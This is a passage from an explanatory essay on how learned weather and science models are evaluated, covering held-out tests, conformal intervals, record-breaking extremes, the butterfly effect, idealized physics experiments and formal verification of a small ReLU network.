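Forecasters judge AIFS mainly by running it on past dates and comparing its forecasts with what happened, because they can't check an individual forecast against an equation. This works well for ordinary weather, since the past data contain many examples of it. There is much less evidence of how the model performs in weather that the past data lack, which is often the weather people most need a warning about.

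### What a held-out test establishes

*Held-out* data is another name for test data. Suppose a model predicts whether tomorrow will be hotter than some threshold, and it is right in 90% of N held-out cases. If those cases and all future ones are independent draws from the same distribution, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the 90% can be:

probability that the score is off by more than d ≤ 2e^(−2Nd²)

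For N = 1,000 and d = 0.05, the limit is about 1.3%, so before running the test, the developer can be almost 99% sure that the score will be within five percentage points of the true accuracy. The formula does not depend on how the model works, so it applies to a neural network as well as to a simulation.

Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that this guarantee requires developers not to use the test data to choose the model. Suppose someone tests 100 models on the same 100 cases, each model has a true accuracy of 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The highest score will usually be 96% or more through luck alone.

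The guarantee also requires future cases to come from the same distribution as the test cases. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, whose early symptoms became less useful for prediction as the virus mutated. Using a model can also change the conditions it predicts, for instance when a government keeps a lockdown in place because of an epidemic forecast.

Weather forecasts don't fully meet these requirements. Consecutive days resemble each other, so a year of forecasts contains fewer than 365 independent cases. The climate is also warming, so next year's weather won't come from quite the same distribution as weather in the 1980s.

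### Intervals with a guarantee

A test score describes average accuracy, but someone using a forecast may want to know how far off it could be. *Conformal prediction* uses past errors to put an interval around each new prediction. The developer takes n cases that the model did not train on and lists the size of its error in each. To get an interval that contains the truth with probability 1 − α, the rule is:

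k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up
q = the kth smallest of the n errors
interval = prediction ± q

Suppose nine past forecasts were off by 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6 °C. For an 80% interval, k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth smallest error, 1.8 °C. The interval for a forecast of 24 °C is then 22.2 to 25.8 °C.

The rule works because, if the new case comes from the same distribution as the other nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10 among the ten errors. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is no larger than q. This holds even for a poor model, though its intervals will be wide. Nine cases are too few for a 95% interval, because k would be 10 and they supply only nine errors.

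The coverage guarantee is an average over all kinds of days. Suppose 2% of days bring record heat and a 90% interval misses the temperature on all of them. The interval still meets its guarantee if it covers 91.8% of the other days. If such heat later occurs on 10% of days, coverage drops to about 83%.

Coverage also drops if the model's errors grow. If new conditions double every error in the nine-case example, a new error fits within 1.8 °C only if it would previously have been within 0.9 °C. The fifth smallest error was 0.9 °C, so the "80%" interval now contains the truth about half the time. Some versions of the method give more weight to past cases that resemble the new conditions, but they need an estimate of how much more common such cases have become, and they cannot help if the past data contain none.

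### A test on record-breaking weather

Early studies of how learned models handle extreme weather mostly looked at single events, with mixed results. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, ran a much larger test. For each calendar month and each land grid cell outside Antarctica, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in the ERA5 reanalysis from 1979 to 2017. Those years were part of the training data for nearly all the models in the study. They counted any 2020 value beyond these extremes as a record, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

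One heatwave can break the record in many neighbouring cells and on several days, so these records are not separate events. Across 244,450 cells with two readings a day, only about one reading in 1,100 was a heat record, so a model could do badly on all of them and still have an excellent overall score.

Zhang and colleagues compared HRES, the high-resolution single forecast from ECMWF's physical model, with the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and with operational versions of the first two. Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most forecast lengths, and all three learned models had smaller wind errors at nearly all lengths.

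The ranking reversed for record-breaking heat, cold and wind. HRES had the smallest errors at almost every forecast length, and its lead was largest in the first few days. The result was the same in 2018 and with the operational versions.

The learned models usually forecast heat records as too cool, cold records as too warm and wind records as too weak, and they predicted too few records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken, while those of HRES grew much less or hardly at all. A model that could never forecast anything beyond the old record would make errors roughly like these. It would be at least 1 °C too cool when a heat record was broken by 1 °C, and at least 3 °C too cool when it was broken by 3 °C. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that the learned models have a soft ceiling near the most extreme values in their training data.

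They also found that the learned models' predictions of when a record would occur were positively correlated, and concluded that these models tend to make errors on the same events. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because two perfect forecasts of the same weather would be correlated too. The models also all erred in the same direction, which is better evidence. If they share errors, a forecaster should not be much reassured when several learned models predict that a record is unlikely.

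### Selecting the extreme days

Judging forecasts only on days that turned out to be extreme rewards exaggeration. Someone who predicts record heat every day will score well on the record days and badly on all the others. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. To guard against it, Zhang and colleagues also reported errors over all cases and used measures that count false alarms. They then selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, keeping only those where both HRES and the operational GraphCast predicted a record, and HRES still did better.

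Selecting extreme days can also make the best possible forecast look biased. GraphCast and similar models are trained to minimize squared error, so they learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44 °C, and the old record is 41 °C. The best forecast by squared error is 40 °C. On the days that break the record, the temperature averages 43 °C, so the forecast is 3 °C too low. On the days that break it by more than 2 °C, the forecast is 4 °C too low. The error grows with the margin above the record, even though the model is able to predict record temperatures and 40 °C is the best forecast it could make.

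*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves that this effect holds in general and argues that growing underprediction therefore doesn't establish that a model fails to extrapolate. The effect is weaker for HRES because HRES is a single simulated outcome rather than an average.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that HRES, a single forecast from ECMWF's physical model, had a much smaller error on heat records than the average of ECMWF's physical ensemble. Both forecasts come from solving physical equations, so averaging alone can make a model look poor on records.

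The comparison also depends on which data represent the truth. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored the original learned models against ERA5, but scored HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, which supplies HRES's starting state. Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar test for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against both datasets. The table gives the root-mean-square errors of two-day forecasts for cases that were records in ERA5.

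| Records and reference data | GraphCast | HRES |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, against ERA5 | 1.42 °C | 2.27 °C |
| Heat, against the operational analysis | 1.40 °C | 0.87 °C |
| Wind, against ERA5 | 1.59 m/s | 1.35 m/s |
| Wind, against the operational analysis | 1.51 m/s | 1.16 m/s |

For heat, each model is more accurate than the other when scored against the dataset that supplied its starting state. This remained true when Van Velthoven and colleagues kept only the cases where both models had forecast a record, so controlling for the forecaster's dilemma does not settle which model forecasts heat better. The wind result is stronger because HRES is more accurate against both datasets, although GraphCast did as well or better in the cases where both models had forecast a record.

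The original study is also limited because it covers only two years, leaves out rain, and tests only models that give a single forecast. Developers have since built learned ensembles. The test was easier for GraphCast because the version that forecast 2020 was trained on data up to 2019, which may have included weather that broke the 1979–2017 records, but it still did worse than HRES.

### Newer models that forecast probabilities

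Zhang and colleagues expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble, because they train on the same historical data. *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reported in June that the team was testing this. Two preprints from October 2026 suggest otherwise, at least for heat.

Wessel and colleagues compared two of Google's learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physical ensemble for 2022. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the physical ensemble, and GenCast scored 21% better. Depending on the forecast length, 39 to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for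 WeatherNext 2.

These figures use the operational analysis as the truth, and Google had adjusted both models to that dataset. When the forecasts were scored against ERA5, the models' advantage was inconsistent and sometimes disappeared. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against observations from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 still did better on record-breaking weather, by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours.

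The physical ensemble's problem was partly that its forecasts were too close together. A simple statistical correction, fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019, improved its Brier score for records by 14% and cut the share of records it missed entirely to 9–16%.

The study also shows why average coverage is not enough. Temperatures in the hottest 10% occurred 1.14 times as often as the uncorrected physical ensemble predicted, but records occurred 1.48 times as often. WeatherNext 2's ratio stayed close to 1, even for records.

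Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on records set in 2022. All four beat the physical ensemble on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5, at every forecast length from two to ten days that was tested. Three of the four also did better on wind records, but two of those were no longer better for the most extreme winds at longer forecast lengths.

For heat, the learned models' lead grew as the threshold moved further beyond the old record. However, only 28 cases exceeded the old record by at least twice the usual year-to-year variation in the monthly maximum, and some of these may belong to the same heatwave. At this threshold, WeatherNext 2's two-day forecasts scored 61% better than the physical ensemble's over all cases, including those where such heat didn't occur, but 18% worse by a related measure on the 28 where it did. Its overall advantage came from fewer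 false alarms, since the physical ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often. Fewer false alarms are useful, but they don't show that the model would give better warning of an extraordinary heatwave.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) covers 178 tropical cyclones and finds that the two operational learned ensembles it tested improved on ECMWF's ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than globally.

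### Removing the extremes from training

Record-breaking weather is only a rough test of extrapolation, because the training data may include similar weather from somewhere else. Researchers have more control if they remove the extremes from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this in 2025 by training Nvidia's FourCastNet without the strongest tropical cyclones. Zhang and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the model forecasts tropical cyclones substantially better when its training data include such events. Training on the weaker storms left in the data evidently did not make up for the missing ones.

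StormGen, a different kind of model, gave a more encouraging result. It generates possible rainstorms, which engineers can use to estimate flood risk where rainfall records are short. According to *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), its developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm windows from training, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave it the first rainfall of each withheld storm and had it generate 32 possible continuations. Many of these fell within the range of duration and peak intensity excluded from training.

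The two results are compatible. StormGen's developers specified that each storm belonged to an extreme type, whereas a forecasting model has to infer that from the state of the atmosphere. Generating storms of a plausible size is also easier than predicting what a particular storm will do.

### Whether physics extrapolates and fitted models do not

Sebastian Engelke, a co-author of the study of records, offered an explanation for its results in KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026). He said that neural networks struggle to predict beyond the values in their training data, whereas physical models are based on fundamental laws, so their forecasts remain reliable when the atmosphere enters a state nobody has observed.

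The laws hold in new conditions, but simulations also contain numbers that people tuned under old ones. Suppose the rod's true conductivity is 1 + u, where u is the temperature, but a modeller who doesn't know this uses a constant k. Under weak, even heating of f = 0.8, the middle of the rod reaches a temperature of 0.095, and tuning the program to match gives k = 1.05. If the heating rises to f = 32, the program predicts 3.8, but the true temperature is 2. The program conserves heat in both cases, but the tuned conductivity is right only for a cool rod.

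Weather models have many tuned parts, such as the formula that links cloudiness to humidity, and the laws of physics alone cannot guarantee that these parts will work well. HRES's success on wind records is good evidence that its tuned parts worked well enough in those conditions.

Fitted models can sometimes extrapolate. The rule that divides the heating by π² is still exactly right when the sine-shaped heating is five times stronger than in any of its examples, but it fails under uniform heating of ordinary strength. Extrapolation works only if the relationship that the model learned still holds, and that relationship can fail even when every value is within the range of past data.

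GraphCast and AIFS forecast Dubai's 2024 rainfall up to eight days ahead, even though it was about twice the regional maximum in the training data, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). The researchers who studied the case think the models had learned from similar events in other regions, which they call *translocation*. This may also help with many of the records in the larger studies. For example, Britain's first 40 °C day, in July 2022, was unprecedented there but would have been normal in many deserts. Dubai is only one event, so it shows that a learned model can extrapolate far beyond a local record but not how often it will do so successfully.

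Learned models can also struggle with unusual events that don't necessarily break records for wind or temperature. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physical models overall but did worse on the rare typhoons that turn suddenly.

Global warming is a harder case because it changes conditions everywhere, so the training data may not include any region with similar conditions. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) tested early learned models on a version of the 2017 storm at California's Oroville Dam set in a warmer future climate. Forecasts from two of the models lost almost all of the warming's effect within 24 hours. Nobody can observe that future storm, so the paper compared the forecasts with a physical simulation, which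 has tuned parts of its own.

So the general argument is too strong in both directions, but physical models have an advantage. Their developers know which parts come from established laws and which they tuned, so they can ask whether new conditions are likely to make the tuned parts inaccurate. Nobody has a similar breakdown of a neural network's weights.

Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data, so that a network can learn from events that are physically possible but have not yet happened. The network would then depend on how well the simulation extrapolates, and would pick up any mistakes in the simulation's tuned parts.

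## Whether accurate predictions show that the physics was learned

Tests on past weather, even record-breaking weather, compare a forecast with what happened next. Some users need to know what would have happened if one thing had been different, and no record contains that answer. A model can forecast accurately and still get such questions wrong.

In the rod example, if the heating always has the sine shape, the temperature in the middle is always 1.414 times the temperature a quarter of the way along. A model that uses only this ratio can predict the middle temperature without error. Now suppose somebody holds a third ice bath against the quarter point. The model would predict that the middle also drops to zero, but the heater still warms it, and under the usual heating the true temperature there is 0.53. The four-piece program needs only one change, fixing u₁ at zero, and then gives 0.56,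 which is 5% too hot, as before.

Someone who wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow can rely on a statistical pattern, because nobody is going to change the conditions under which it holds. Other users can't, because they need to know what happens when conditions change. An engineer changes a design to see the effect, and a climate scientist asks how the air would behave over a warmer ocean. Even an ordinary ensemble forecast depends on how a model responds to small changes in its starting state.

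### How a tiny disturbance should grow

The best-studied response is to a very small change in the starting weather. People call any such sensitivity the butterfly effect, but meteorologists often use the term for a more specific idea that goes back to a 1969 paper by Edward Lorenz.

Suppose a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches 1, and the error doubles every day whatever its size. A forecast with an initial error of 1/8 lasts three days, and one with an initial error of 1/1024 lasts ten. Each halving of the initial error adds a day, so better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. But suppose smaller errors grow faster, so that an error takes a day to grow from 1/2 to 1, half a day from 1/4 to 1/2, a quarter of a day from 1/8 to 1/4, and so on. Then no forecast lasts two days, however good the measurements. Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is like this, with a limit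 of about two weeks, because errors in small features grow quickly and spread to larger ones.

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig tested whether learned models behave this way. They started every model from the weather of 26 June 2021, when there were strong storms over North America. For each model they made five forecasts whose starting states differed by only 0.1% of the usual uncertainty. They measured how far the winds at jet-stream height drifted apart over three days by adding up the variance among the five forecasts for the two horizontal wind components.

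As a reference, Selz and Craig ran ICON, a conventional German model that solves the physical equations of the atmosphere, with grid spacings of 2.5, 20, 40 and 80 km. At 2.5 km it simulates storm clouds directly, and at 80 km its output is about as smooth as that of most learned models, so the coarse runs show whether smoothness alone removes the effect. Selz and Craig compared ICON with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, FourCastNet, Microsoft's Aurora, Google's learned ensemble model GenCast, and NeuralGCM, a Google hybrid that solves the equations for the large-scale flow and uses a network for clouds, radiation and other small-scale processes.

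They looked for six characteristics that earlier simulations had linked to the butterfly effect. The runs of the learned and hybrid models fell into two groups, which the table calls quiet and noisy.

| Characteristic | ICON | Quiet runs | Noisy runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences grow very fast at first | Yes, about 100,000-fold in 12 hours at 2.5 km | No | To varying degrees |
| Growth occurs where rain is falling | Yes | No | No |
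| The pattern differs from that of an ordinary ensemble | Yes, correlation about 0.2 | No, above 0.5 | Varies |
| Growth starts at small scales | Yes | No | Partly |
| Air spreading out from storms drives most of the growth | Yes, over 50% | No, 30–40% | No |
| Forecasts have a time limit | Yes, 12–13 days | No | 15–17 days in the clearest cases |

The time limits come from longer runs with ten sizes of initial difference, which required too much computation for ICON at 2.5 km. Even at 80 km, ICON showed all six characteristics at least roughly, so a coarse grid doesn't explain why the learned models lacked them.

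### Noise that looked like physics

Selz and Craig found that the fast growth in the noisy runs, which makes them seem to come halfway to the right behaviour, was an artefact of the computation. The growth was spread evenly over the map instead of following the rain. At small scales, the disturbances also stopped growing at a level at least ten times too low. Real disturbances would have kept growing until they reached about twice the normal variance, which is how much two unrelated states of the weather should differ.

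The processor also affected the results. Learned models normally run on graphics processors (GPUs), which often use less precise arithmetic, so their rounding errors can be larger than the tiny differences under study. When Selz and Craig ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors (CPUs), the fast growth disappeared, which put these runs in the quiet group with Pangu-Weather and Aurora. GraphCast became about five times less noisy on a CPU but stayed in the noisy group. GenCast was noisy too, though Selz and Craig could run it only on a GPU.

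If the researchers had measured only the initial growth and the time limit, they might have concluded that GraphCast had learned the butterfly effect. The other four characteristics showed that this conclusion would have been wrong, because noise has no tendency to concentrate where it rains.

The study used only one starting date, and it compared the learned models with another model, ICON, because nobody can rerun the real atmosphere. Still, ICON's results agree with earlier simulations and with theory about how storms amplify errors, while the learned models' results differed from one another and in some cases changed when the same model ran on another processor.

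The failure may matter little for everyday forecasting. From about the second day, differences grew at a similar rate in all the models, and real forecasts start with uncertainties a thousand times larger than those in the experiment. Earlier work suggests that the butterfly effect becomes dominant only when the initial uncertainty falls to about 10% of its present level. Selz and Craig see no sign that its absence harms current forecasts, but they think it could matter in rare situations, such as when a tropical cyclone moves into the middle latitudes and changes character.

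A related fault does appear at ordinary levels of uncertainty. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* describes a study, led by Hisu Kim and Jin-Ho Yoon, of GenCast's forecasts for 2021. Large weather systems behaved realistically, but at scales below about 400 km the wind's energy gradually rose during a forecast, whereas in physical models it falls. The rotating and spreading parts of the wind were also equally strong at these scales, as they would be in random noise. Kim and Yoon found similar behaviour in ECMWF's operational learned ensemble. GenCast nevertheless often outperforms physical models on ordinary forecast scores.

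### Accuracy gained by leaving physics out

Selz and Craig blame the training data. The errors in the analyses that the models learn from are about a thousand times as large as the differences between the starting states in their experiment. On their account, minimising squared or absolute error on such data does not train a network to treat two almost identical states differently.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*: training data leave out small and fast features. They tested this on the Lorenz 96 system, a simplified stand-in for the atmosphere with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but did not reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of small errors. Networks trained on the full data did reproduce it,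 but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. Its developers trained separate versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version stayed skilful for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect. The 1-hour version, run on its own, showed something like the effect but stayed skilful for only 2.0 days. Part of that loss may come from errors accumulating over 24 times as many steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that the 1-hour version has the real effect, because even full-resolution ERA5 leaves out much small-scale detail, and an hour is far longer than the time step of the physical model behind ERA5. They also consider the 1-hour version's excess variation at the smallest scales a warning sign.

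They also trained a network on ERA5 with inputs and outputs swapped, and it recovered earlier weather with useful skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the forecasting version. This is surprising because running physical equations backwards should fail almost at once. If the rod's heater is switched off, a temperature wave sin(nπx) shrinks by a factor of e^(−n²π²t). By time 0.01, the broad wave sin(πx) has lost 9% of its height, while the ripple sin(10πx) has shrunk about 19,000-fold. A program that runs the equation backwards has to multiply the ripple by 19,000, so an error of 0.0001 in its height becomes 1.9. A network trained only on the broad wave can recover the past by multiplying the wave's height by 1.10.

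The two explanations are compatible. The Lorenz 96 data contained no measurement errors, so missing detail is enough to remove the butterfly effect in that system, but errors in real analyses could remove it as well. The networks trained on the complete data also used squared error, which suggests that this loss is not the main cause of the missing butterfly effect. If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, learned models forecast well partly because they include the average influence of small features without the rapid errors that those features bring. High accuracy would then be poor evidence that a model had learned all the physics, since some of the accuracy would come from leaving part of the physics out.

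### Pushing the model and watching what happens

Larger disturbances give a more favourable picture. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four textbook experiments on Pangu-Weather. They started from average weather for a season, which is smoother than any real day in the training data. Left alone, the model would drift away from this average, so at each step they subtracted the drift:

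x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − (N(x̄) − x̄) + f

Here N is one step of Pangu-Weather, x̄ is the average weather and f is any extra heating. With no disturbance, x stays at x̄, so any departure from x̄ must come from the change the experimenters made. They expected a local change to affect the whole globe immediately, because nothing in the training prevents it.

In one experiment on a learned weather model, researchers created an area of low pressure over the North Pacific by lowering the height of a pressure surface by 100 metres, but left out the winds that normally circle a low. After an hour the air was moving inward at about 5 metres per second. After three hours it had reached 10 metres per second and was turning to the right, as the Earth's rotation requires in the northern hemisphere. After six hours it blew nearly parallel to the contours of the low, which had partly filled in. On the equator,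 where the rotation has much less effect on horizontal winds, the air turned more slowly.

The other three experiments also came out roughly as theory predicts. Weak, steady heating of 0.1 °C a day in the tropics produced a train of waves that reached the middle latitudes. A disturbance at the start of the Pacific storm track grew into a realistic storm with fronts. Weak low-pressure areas in the tropical Atlantic died out, but those stronger than about 5 hectopascals grew into hurricanes. When Hakim and Masanam removed all the moisture from the air, a low that had intensified with moisture present decayed instead.

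Hakim and Masanam conclude that the model "encodes realistic physics". The pressure experiment is the best evidence for this, since real weather almost never contains a deep low with no wind around it. The storm and hurricane experiments are weaker evidence. Their starting disturbances came from a statistical fit to real weather, so each low had the winds, temperatures and humidity that usually accompany one, and a model that had only memorised typical sequences might have continued them correctly. They also compared the results with published theory and earlier studies, not with the same experiments in a physical model.

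A master's thesis, *Results from Idealized Testing of Machine Learning Atmosphere Models* (2026), repeated and extended the experiments on several popular models. When given a low-pressure system without winds, all of the models moved towards a balance between wind and pressure. In tests of how waves grow, most produced at least one physically unrealistic feature. The thesis describes the results as ranging from "qualitatively correct" to "physically implausible", depending on the test.

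Models also differ in how they use new information. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) gave four learned models perfect values of one variable, such as wind, partway through a 60-day forecast and checked whether the other variables improved. The four behaved very differently overall, but two general-purpose models spread the correction sensibly to other variables, even in the tropics. This matters to agencies deciding what a new satellite should measure.

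Pangu-Weather did well in Hakim and Masanam's experiments but failed all of Selz and Craig's tests. The results differ because winds adjust to pressure every day on scales that the training data show clearly, while the data don't show how a disturbance a thousand times smaller than their own errors would grow. Pangu-Weather learned some responses and not others, so the question of whether it "learned the physics" is too vague to answer.

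### A warmer ocean

Climate projections depend on how a model responds to conditions that nobody has observed. One might expect a hybrid model to do better here than a purely learned one, because it keeps the equations of motion. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026), Chen, Leung and colleagues tested NeuralGCM by raising the temperature of the entire ocean surface by the same amount. They made three runs of 36 simulated years at each of 2 and 4 °C of warming, and 20 one-year runs at each of 1, 2, 3 and 4 °C. In most regions, the ocean surface temperature rarely varies by more than 2 °C from year to year, so the larger increases lie well outside the training data.

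NeuralGCM was similar to conventional climate models in its average changes in temperature and rainfall and in the main wind patterns of the lower atmosphere, but it differed in how much the upper levels warmed and how the stratosphere responded. An earlier study by NeuralGCM's developers found plausible responses at 1 and 2 °C of warming but departures from physical expectations at 4 °C. Chen and colleagues point out that the earlier study relied on single runs, in which chance variations can hide a response or be mistaken for one.

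This test again compares NeuralGCM with a set of models that share many equations and perhaps some errors. Agreement with them shows that NeuralGCM responds as current climate science expects, but is weaker evidence about the real climate. NeuralGCM's quiet runs also lacked the butterfly effect, even though the model solves the equations of motion. Keeping those equations therefore does not guarantee the right response when a neural network supplies the clouds and rain.

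Purely learned models gave mixed results in similar tests. Bosong Zhang (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models to Uniform Sea Surface Temperature Warming*, found that they reproduced a physical model's change in rainfall well, but that some got the warming of land or the change in radiation wrong. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, compared several learned models under common rules. Given the observed ocean temperatures for 1979–2024, the models simulated the historical climate as well as a conventional model did, though some warmed too little. Their predictions diverged outside the range of their training data. All the models had passed much the same historical test, so passing it was no basis for choosing which prediction to believe.

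### Altering a binding site

Drug designers use networks that predict how a small molecule sits in a protein, and they often want to know what happens if either one changes. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested such networks on altered versions of an enzyme that holds the molecule ATP in a pocket. In one test, they replaced the amino acids that line the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. In another, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and leaves little room for ATP.

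AlphaFold 3 and similar programs still mostly placed ATP in the pocket. This test can't establish where ATP would really go, or whether a protein altered this heavily would keep its shape. But the change removed most of the physical reasons for the original position and had little effect on the prediction, which suggests that the networks were relying on memorized examples of similar proteins with ATP in place. Predictions based on such examples, like those based on the temperature ratio for the rod, are accurate until someone changes the conditions they depend on.

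### Knowing how a model works and what it learned

It would help to look inside a network and see which rule it follows, but this is difficult. The philosophers of science Boge and Grünke argue in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon* that simulations are hard to follow because they have many interacting sub-models, and networks because the method that produces them sets the weights automatically.

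Florian Boge later divided the opacity of networks into two parts. One is about *how* a network turns data into a function, through training and layers of arithmetic, and the other is about *what* it learned, meaning which features of the data its success depends on. He argues that these are independent because researchers can investigate either one without the other. His example comes from particle physics, where a team trained a network to pick out the signs of a new particle and then removed information about one physical quantity from the data. If the network did much worse without the particle's mass, it must have been using the mass, and the team could learn this without examining the network's weights.

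The rule for the middle of the rod has one weight, 1.414, so its whole computation is visible. Someone who sees only that number might still not realise that it depends on the shape of the heating. The problem is much worse with millions of weights, because a person could trace every multiplication and still learn nothing about the pattern they produce together.

Boge thinks that simulations don't have this second difficulty, because people decided what the equations stand for before they wrote the program. That is true of the heat balance but less true of tuned formulas, whose numbers may be compensating for an error somewhere else. Boge and Grünke had earlier argued that every kind of opacity they identified also exists, to some extent, in science done without computers. The difference between simulations and networks is probably one of degree, but it is large, because every weight in a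 network is tuned.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three things a person might know about a program. *Functional* transparency is knowing which algorithm it carries out. *Structural* transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and the input data. Having one does not guarantee the others. People can have a trained network's code and all its weights and still lack functional transparency, because they don't know what rule the weights implement.

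Creel shows why run transparency matters with the example of a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. Studying the algorithm would not reveal this. Selz and Craig's experiment is an even better example. NeuralGCM had the same weights on both processors, but it showed fast growth on only one of them. The growth came from a rounding error, so it would have been a mistake to attribute it to what the network had learned.

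### Whether tests of behaviour can settle it

Testing a model's responses is easier than reading its weights, but how much the tests prove depends on what else is known about the model. Suppose an engineer knows that a network for the rod is linear, so that each predicted temperature is a weighted sum of the heating at the three points. Three tests, each heating one point alone, reveal all nine weights and therefore determine how the network will respond to any heating. If the network could be any function, even a million tests would not determine its response to an untested heating.

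Weather models are much closer to the second case. Most physical responses vary smoothly, so a model that responds correctly to a low-pressure area over the Pacific will probably do so over the Atlantic. That result doesn't show how the model will respond to a much smaller disturbance or an ocean 4 °C warmer, and the experiments above show that success with one kind of change does not carry over to another. A physical model also needs testing, but it applies the same physical equations to tested and untested cases, so passing a test is some evidence about the untested ones.

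A test can still be strong evidence if a model that had learned only a shortcut would probably fail it. Examples include tests that use a low-pressure system with no wind around it or a binding pocket with its contacts removed. Reproducing features of the training data is weaker evidence. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) found that the winds and pressures in three learned models were about as well balanced as in ERA5, once ERA5 had been smoothed to match them. This is a good sign for the forecasts, but a network that had only learned to produce maps resembling ERA5 would also pass, because those maps are already balanced.

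Tests of behaviour can refute the claim that a model has learned a particular response, or support it for changes like those tested. They can't show which internal rule produces the response, since different rules can give the same answers in every test. Many users only need to know whether the response will be right in the cases they care about.

### When prediction is enough

Some philosophers and many practitioners think it is unreasonable to demand more than prediction. Sullivan (2022) argues that people can gain understanding from a model that is neither simple nor transparent. As *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025) explains, this contradicts the common view that a model must be understandable before it can help anyone understand the world. Boge is less optimistic, and in a later paper quotes a staff member of Foldit, a protein-folding game, who said that AlphaFold had made protein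 structures easier to predict without directly improving anyone's understanding of how the sequence determines the structure.

Much practical work doesn't require resolving this disagreement. A forecaster who issues a forecast every day under familiar conditions soon learns how often the forecasts are right, and that record supports tomorrow's forecast whether or not the model contains any physics. This is close to the computational reliabilism described earlier. Similarly, a chemist can use a network to choose 50 promising molecules out of a million and then test them in the laboratory. If the network has learned a shortcut, the chemist wastes some experiments but doesn't form a false belief, because the evidence comes from the laboratory tests.

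Accurate predictions are not enough reason to trust a model's answer about the effect of a change when nobody can check that answer in time. Suppose a government wants to know whether much better weather instruments could make forecasts useful for a month. The quiet models in Selz and Craig's study imply that they could, since in those models every reduction in the initial error extends the forecast. ICON implies that, by the same measure, forecasts would reach a limit at about 12 or 13 days however good the instruments became. The models make ordinary forecasts of similar quality, so the government could not use their forecast scores to decide which answer to believe.

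## Proving properties of a neural network

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. But a trained network's weights sit in a file and its layers do simple arithmetic with them, so a program can sometimes work out what the network does for infinitely many inputs at once. This makes formal verification possible, with proofs of the form

for every input x in a set D, the output f(x) satisfies a condition P

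People choose a set of inputs D and a property P, and a program called a *verifier* looks for a proof that the network's output satisfies P for every input in D. It may instead find a *counterexample*, which is an input in D whose output violates P, or it may run out of time. A verifier is *sound* if P holds on D whenever it reports a proof.

### Two units and four cases

Many networks use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a network with two such units,

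y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

where x runs from 0 to 1, and suppose an engineer wants a proof that y is never negative. The quickest method, *interval arithmetic*, works out the lowest and highest value of each term separately:

ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1
ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5
so y lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1

These limits are correct but too wide to prove that y ≥ 0. For y to reach −0.5, x would have to be 0 in one term and 1 in the other.

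Splitting the range at x = 0.5 solves the problem. Below 0.5 the second unit outputs zero, so y = x. Above 0.5 both units pass their inputs through, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. In both cases y is not negative, which completes the proof for every x between 0 and 1.

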